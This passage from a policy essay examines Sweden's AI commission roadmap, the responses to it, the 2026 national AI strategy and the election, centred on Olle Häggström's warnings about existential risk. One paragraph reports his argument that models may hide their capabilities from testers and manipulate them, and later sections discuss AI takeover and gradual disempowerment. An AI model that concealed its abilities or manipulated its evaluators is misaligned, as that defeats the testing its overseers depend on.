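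The value placed on a life matters fairly little, because doubling it only halves the risk reduction required. The result depends mainly on the size of the risk and how much of it a Swedish institute could remove. Risks of 0.1% and one in a million could both be called "very low", but the institute looks promising at the first and hopeless at the second. The calculation leaves out lives outside Sweden, as well as the institute's other work, which would make the institute easier to justify.

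### What a small country can do

The commission's position is strongest on how much Sweden could achieve. The leading AI companies are American, and Häggström himself says that regulation has to come first in the United States and then through binding international agreements. A small agency in Stockholm might have no effect on what happens in California, but it could do more about outages, fraud and disinformation at home. Singapore's minister Teo has similarly described her country as a small state that must balance adopting AI with safety. As an example of what such a state can do, Digital Watch mentions a law that requires platforms to remove harmful AI-generated images.

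This is a reason for Sweden to spend little on existential risk, whatever its probability. The commission did not make this argument, and what it wrote about the institute supports the opposite conclusion. It expected the institute to give Sweden "a leading role" in safe AI, and noted that ten countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on standards, research and testing. Sweden also has a say in EU legislation, and the commission wanted the country to argue for lighter rules there.

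How much the institute could learn from testing is uncertain. Häggström sees three problems with the tests that AI companies run before release. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, a capable model may hide what it can do, and the model may manipulate its testers. He concludes that such testing is largely circular and, strictly speaking, useless. This goes too far, because a test that catches a model misbehaving is informative even if a clean result proves little. But the problems he describes do mean that the institute could find no "actual" risk in its laboratory and still not know that the risk was low.

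That leaves international agreements, where the commission repeated the objection that malicious actors would ignore a pause. In a blog post of 28 June 2024, Häggström explained why he considers this kind of pessimism dangerous. People's beliefs about the chances of success have little effect on whether researchers can solve alignment, but they strongly affect whether rivals can agree to hold back, because each rival has less reason to stop if it expects the others to continue. Too much pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling. Häggström was criticising Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who wanted the United States to race ahead of China, and a sentence in a Swedish roadmap will have far less influence than Aschenbrenner's argument. Still, a small country can do little about the risk except through agreements with others.

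Häggström would also have to show that the pessimism is excessive. In 2025 he answered that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. That is plausible, but governments that don't want a catastrophe can still race if they believe it is very unlikely.

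## Responses and Swedish policy, 2025 to 2026

Slottner does not appear to have answered Häggström's criticism of the roadmap in public, nor do Svanberg, Sundin, the computer scientist Fredrik Heintz or the other commissioners. Other people also criticised the roadmap, mostly for reasons that had little to do with his.

### Question Zero and the young researchers

*The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero* (Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum, 2024) was among the first responses, appearing within ten days of the roadmap's handover. Question Zero is whether AI is the right tool for a problem at all. It is a natural question to ask a commission that wanted the whole country to use more AI.

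Häggström also objects to treating more AI as the default, but he worries about different systems. A municipality that asks Question Zero may decide not to let a chatbot sort applications for elderly care, and some applicants may be better off, but that decision would not affect what OpenAI or Anthropic trains next. If governments banned superintelligence, the municipality would still have to ask Question Zero about the tools it can already buy.

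The Young Academy of Sweden, an organisation of younger researchers, shared the commission's overall ambition but thought its proposals could stifle free research. It wanted open competition for all research money, academic experts in the proposed new bodies, and better access to data. The academy's summary does not mention existential risk, although one of the four members responsible for the response, Pierre Nyquist, is a mathematician at Chalmers, like Häggström.

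The request for academic experts is closest to the complaint that nobody on the commission had studied AI safety professionally. The academy argued that researchers know both the possibilities and the risks of AI. But adding more academics would not necessarily have brought in anyone who works on loss of control, which Swedish computer scientists had mostly left out of their op-eds.

### The consultation round

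The Young Academy was taking part in a consultation round (*remiss*), the Swedish procedure in which agencies, universities and organisations comment in writing on a government inquiry. The responses arrived in early June 2025. The proposal for a safety institute gave respondents an obvious opportunity to raise catastrophic risk.

RISE, Sweden's state-owned research institute, opposed the proposal in *Remissvar avseende AI-kommissionens slutbetänkande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (RISE, 2025). It argued that a new institute would take a lot of time and work to set up, and that a national programme of applied research would achieve the same goals faster. RISE had a stake in the outcome, since it wanted to build the programme around an "AI alliance" it had started.

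RISE understood the difference between safety and security, which are both *säkerhet* in Swedish. It described AI safety as developing AI that does no harm and does not overstep its purpose, and noted that the world spends very little money on it. That description could cover alignment, but the examples RISE gave were bias, misuse, and weaknesses in algorithms and data, which are all problems with present systems.

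The trade association TechSverige, which represents about 1,400 technology companies, gave a milder response in *Remissvar avseende betänkandet Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (TechSverige, 2025). It did not oppose the institute, but it found the commission's reasons weak and the description of the institute's task undeveloped. It asked what an institute would contribute that other research could not. It also pointed out that the authorities named in the proposal were mainly security agencies, and thought an institute should deal with more than risks in society.

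A wider remit might not have suited Häggström, because an institute with other work besides risk could have had less time to work on loss of control. TechSverige also argued in its response that organisations should handle AI risks within their existing security work, because it saw AI as one digital tool among many. Häggström's main argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would no longer be a tool.

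KTH, which would have had the institute as a neighbour, largely endorsed the roadmap. In *Roadmap for AI leads the way* (KTH, 2025), KTH's president, Anders Söderholm, highlighted Cybercampus Sweden and did not mention the institute. He recommended research on narrow AI, meaning systems for specific applications, because Swedish universities and companies are well placed to compete there. Häggström does not fear such systems, so Sweden would add little to the danger he describes by following this advice. Söderholm also politely corrected the commission's call for lighter regulation, asking for a more balanced view of EU rules that weighs the restrictions against the rights and security they protect.

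AI Sweden (2025), the national centre for applied AI, welcomed the roadmap but wanted clearer priorities and more emphasis on putting AI to use. Its managing director, Martin Svensson, had served on the commission.

RISE's and TechSverige's comments on security do not mention existential risk, and neither do the summaries that KTH and AI Sweden published. These organisations develop AI, sell it or promote its use, and the ministry had asked them about a plan for competitiveness, so their silence is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Still, a civil servant who read these texts would have felt no pressure to revise the passage on "speculative risks".

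### What the government adopted

Computer Weekly reported that Slottner promised a review and "prompt" action during 2025 when he received the roadmap. By June, TechSverige was complaining that the consultation had mostly delayed the work. The group had wanted the commission to stay on and prepare the most urgent proposals, but the government let the commission end.

The 2026 budget provided more money and paid for several of the commission's proposals. AI Sweden welcomed this in *Government's AI investments mark a first step* (2025). Slottner (2025) put the AI and data package at about SEK 0.5 billion a year until 2030 in *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen*, a set of press conference slides. The commission's proposals would have cost an average of SEK 2.3 billion a year over the first five years, so the package was roughly a fifth of that. The real share was higher because the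 government also paid for AI research outside the package.

*Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden), an annex to the national strategy of February 2026, contains the fullest list of measures.

| The commission's proposal | The government's follow-up |
|---|---|
| A national AI strategy in 2025 | Presented in February 2026 |
| An "AI workshop" for public bodies | Funded, with full operation planned for 2030 |
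| A subsidised "AI factory" for computing power | Part of the Swedish share paid for Mimer, in Linköping |
| Centres of excellence in AI research | A programme with at least SEK 100 million a year for AI |
| An institute for AI safety | No measure in the action plan |

The government does not explain in the plan why it left out the institute, and it does not appear to have created one since. Cost is a poor explanation, because the institute would have taken about SEK 35 million a year on average, some 7% of the package. The doubts that RISE and TechSverige raised may have mattered more. The plan lists money for Cybercampus Sweden, where the commission had wanted more research on AI and cybersecurity, but that appropriation dates from the parliamentary year 2023/24, before the roadmap existed.

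### Existential risk in the national strategy

The government presented the strategy on 20 February 2026, according to AI Sweden (2026). It used the roadmap as one of its starting points and kept the goal of being in the world's top ten. *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) mentions existential risk only in part of one sentence, in a paragraph about digital inclusion. The government writes that worries about AI "leading to future existential risks need to be taken seriously", along with worries about inappropriate use and effects on work.

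The government dropped the commission's claim that the probability is very low, which is an improvement, since the commission had offered no evidence for it. The government then writes that individuals need guidance on using AI, information about the rules and a basic understanding of how to use it securely, and that public libraries should help. These measures make sense for people who are nervous about everyday uses of AI, such as a chatbot at the tax office, but nothing in the strategy would protect against a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The government does not discuss loss of control over advanced AI or the alignment problem anywhere in the strategy.

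In the foreword, Kristersson and Slottner suggest that people may worry about handing over too much responsibility to AI because they do not know how it works. That surely explains some people's worries, but not those of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

In a passage of the foreword about retraining workers, the two ministers also write that "applying the brake" has never been a recipe for success. Nine months earlier, in Lund, Häggström had called for an emergency brake on the most powerful AI systems so that alignment research could catch up. The ministers were not answering him, but the positions are hard to reconcile. Häggström wants to stop a small number of companies from building one kind of system, and a government could do that while encouraging hospitals and tax offices to use the AI that already exists. Kristersson and Slottner write about new technology in general, without distinguishing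 between building more powerful systems and using existing ones.

In its announcement, *Sweden's first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top 10 ranking* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026), the government promises to push for stable international rules. Häggström considers binding international agreements essential, but the announcement focuses on "existing risks", and the strategy's passages on international work are mostly about competitiveness, standards, security and simpler EU law.

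### Handing over decisions bit by bit

One kind of loss of control, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, depends partly on decisions made in Sweden. In the Lund lecture, Häggström described how people could lose power without any machine seizing it. Organisations under pressure to be efficient would take people out of one decision after another, and companies that refused on principle would lose out to competitors, until humans no longer took part in running society.

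His example was medicine. In one of two recent studies in *Nature*, doctors who had access to an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did alone. The study covered only diagnosis through a text interface, and Häggström did not think that AI had overtaken doctors yet. If it does, he expects society to still insist that a human doctor decide. Doctors would then be formally responsible for decisions they do not dare to change and may not understand.

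The government's plans for the public sector point in this direction. The government wants Sweden to lead the world in using AI in public administration, with more automation of permits and better accuracy in health care. It also says that individuals must be able to understand, examine and appeal decisions, and that public bodies must be able to review how they use AI. These conditions would slow the process Häggström describes if agencies keep to them even when doing so takes time and money. The government also holds that users of AI should answer for its consequences, including unintended ones, which could put doctors in the position he predicts.

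### A contact point for AI companies

The nearest thing to a safety body came on 9 July 2026, five months after the strategy, when the government gave a new task to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency FRA. *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (Regeringen, 2026) requires the centre to coordinate the country's work against AI-driven cyber threats and to act as the national contact point for companies that make advanced AI models.

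The government's reason was that the latest models find software flaws much faster than before. This can help defenders repair their systems, but it also gives them less time before an attacker exploits a flaw, and it enables more people to carry out advanced attacks. With the existing routines, it was difficult to analyse and rank flaws quickly enough.

The commission had intended its institute to handle contact with large AI companies, among other tasks. Most of those other tasks are missing from the centre's assignment. The centre is to analyse risks from advanced models within cybersecurity, so its task does not cover whether a model stays under human control, unless that affects an attack on computer systems. The centre had until 13 November to report back orally, and its proposals for further work had to fit within the agency's expected budget.

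The decision shows that the government could act within months once a danger from advanced AI had become concrete. Waiting for a concrete danger is reasonable with cyberattacks, because they come in all sizes and an agency can learn from the small ones. The approach is poorly suited to an AI takeover, the danger Häggström warns about. He argues that alignment has to work before superintelligence exists, so a government that waits for equally clear evidence may get it too late.

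### The exchange in Opulens

In January 2026 the columnist Nette Wermeld Enström also called for action, in two pieces for the Swedish magazine Opulens. She wrote about AI researchers who warn of disaster, Yoshua Bengio in particular, and about why people fail to respond. She drew on Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that people find their freedom hard to bear and persuade themselves that they have none. In the AI debate, she argued, people do this by believing that development is inevitable. She answered that "even passivity is a choice", and that every failure to regulate is one too.

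Häggström took up her argument in his essay of 19 January. He recognised the attitude from a podcast conversation with Adam Cwejman, political editor of the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten. Häggström wrote that Cwejman knew the subject well but, after listing the political and commercial obstacles to changing course, concluded that it was too late. Häggström accepted that the obstacles exist but objected that nobody can call them insurmountable before anyone has tried to overcome them.

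The Swedish government's action plan contains dozens of measures, but none is an attempt to get other countries to limit the most powerful AI systems. Such an attempt might well fail, but the government has not made one.

Häggström asks for "strong interventions from legislators and other societal actors" without saying what the Swedish parliament should pass or what Swedish ministers should propose in Brussels. In Lund he had asked his audience to help mobilise public opinion, which he said polls showed to be against building superhuman AI. Neither text sets out a policy that a minister could adopt.

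On 10 February the author Patrik Stigsson replied to the essay under the heading "Är AI ett hot?" ("Is AI a threat?"). Opulens introduced him as someone who did not share the view that the race to superintelligence must be curbed.

The suspension of Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models, prompted Häggström to turn to European policy in June. In the subtitle of a post about Europe's future, he called the suspension a wake-up call for "those of us who have paid too little attention to AI geopolitics". The admission was fair, since his 2023 answer to Sundin about China had been one of the weakest parts of his case.

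### The 2026 election

On 11 September 2026, two days before the parliamentary election, Häggström was due to discuss AI with Anders Ådahl, a Centre Party member of parliament, at a seminar at Chalmers. The question in the announcement, *Politiken möter vetenskapen* (Chalmers, 2026), was why so little had been heard about AI in the campaign, given how much the technology could change society. The announcement described Ådahl as one of the few members of parliament who had raised the issue.

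The premise seems right. Cole (2026), in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*, lists migration, climate, elderly care, health care, growth and unemployment as themes of the Social Democratic campaign, but not AI. The way parliament divides its work may be part of the explanation. Ådahl was deputy chair of the Committee on Industry and Trade, which deals with AI as a matter of business, innovation and competitiveness. The government had set up the commission in the same terms.

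The left-leaning parties and the Centre Party won 176 of the 349 seats but could not agree on a government. After more than two months the Centre Party changed sides, and on 30 November parliament approved Kristersson for another term. On 4 December he presented his ministers and policy statement, as announced in *Sveriges nya regering* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). The Moderates, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals now govern with a combined 136 seats.

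*Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (Xinhua, 2026) lists economic growth, security, organised crime, and climate and energy policy as priorities and does not mention AI. The news report is short, so this omission does not rule out new plans. But Kristersson signed the foreword to the AI strategy, and there is no sign yet that he intends to change it. Change is most likely to come from Ådahl's party, the Centre Party. Its leader, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, is now deputy prime minister and minister for business and industry, and the government has to review the strategy every year.
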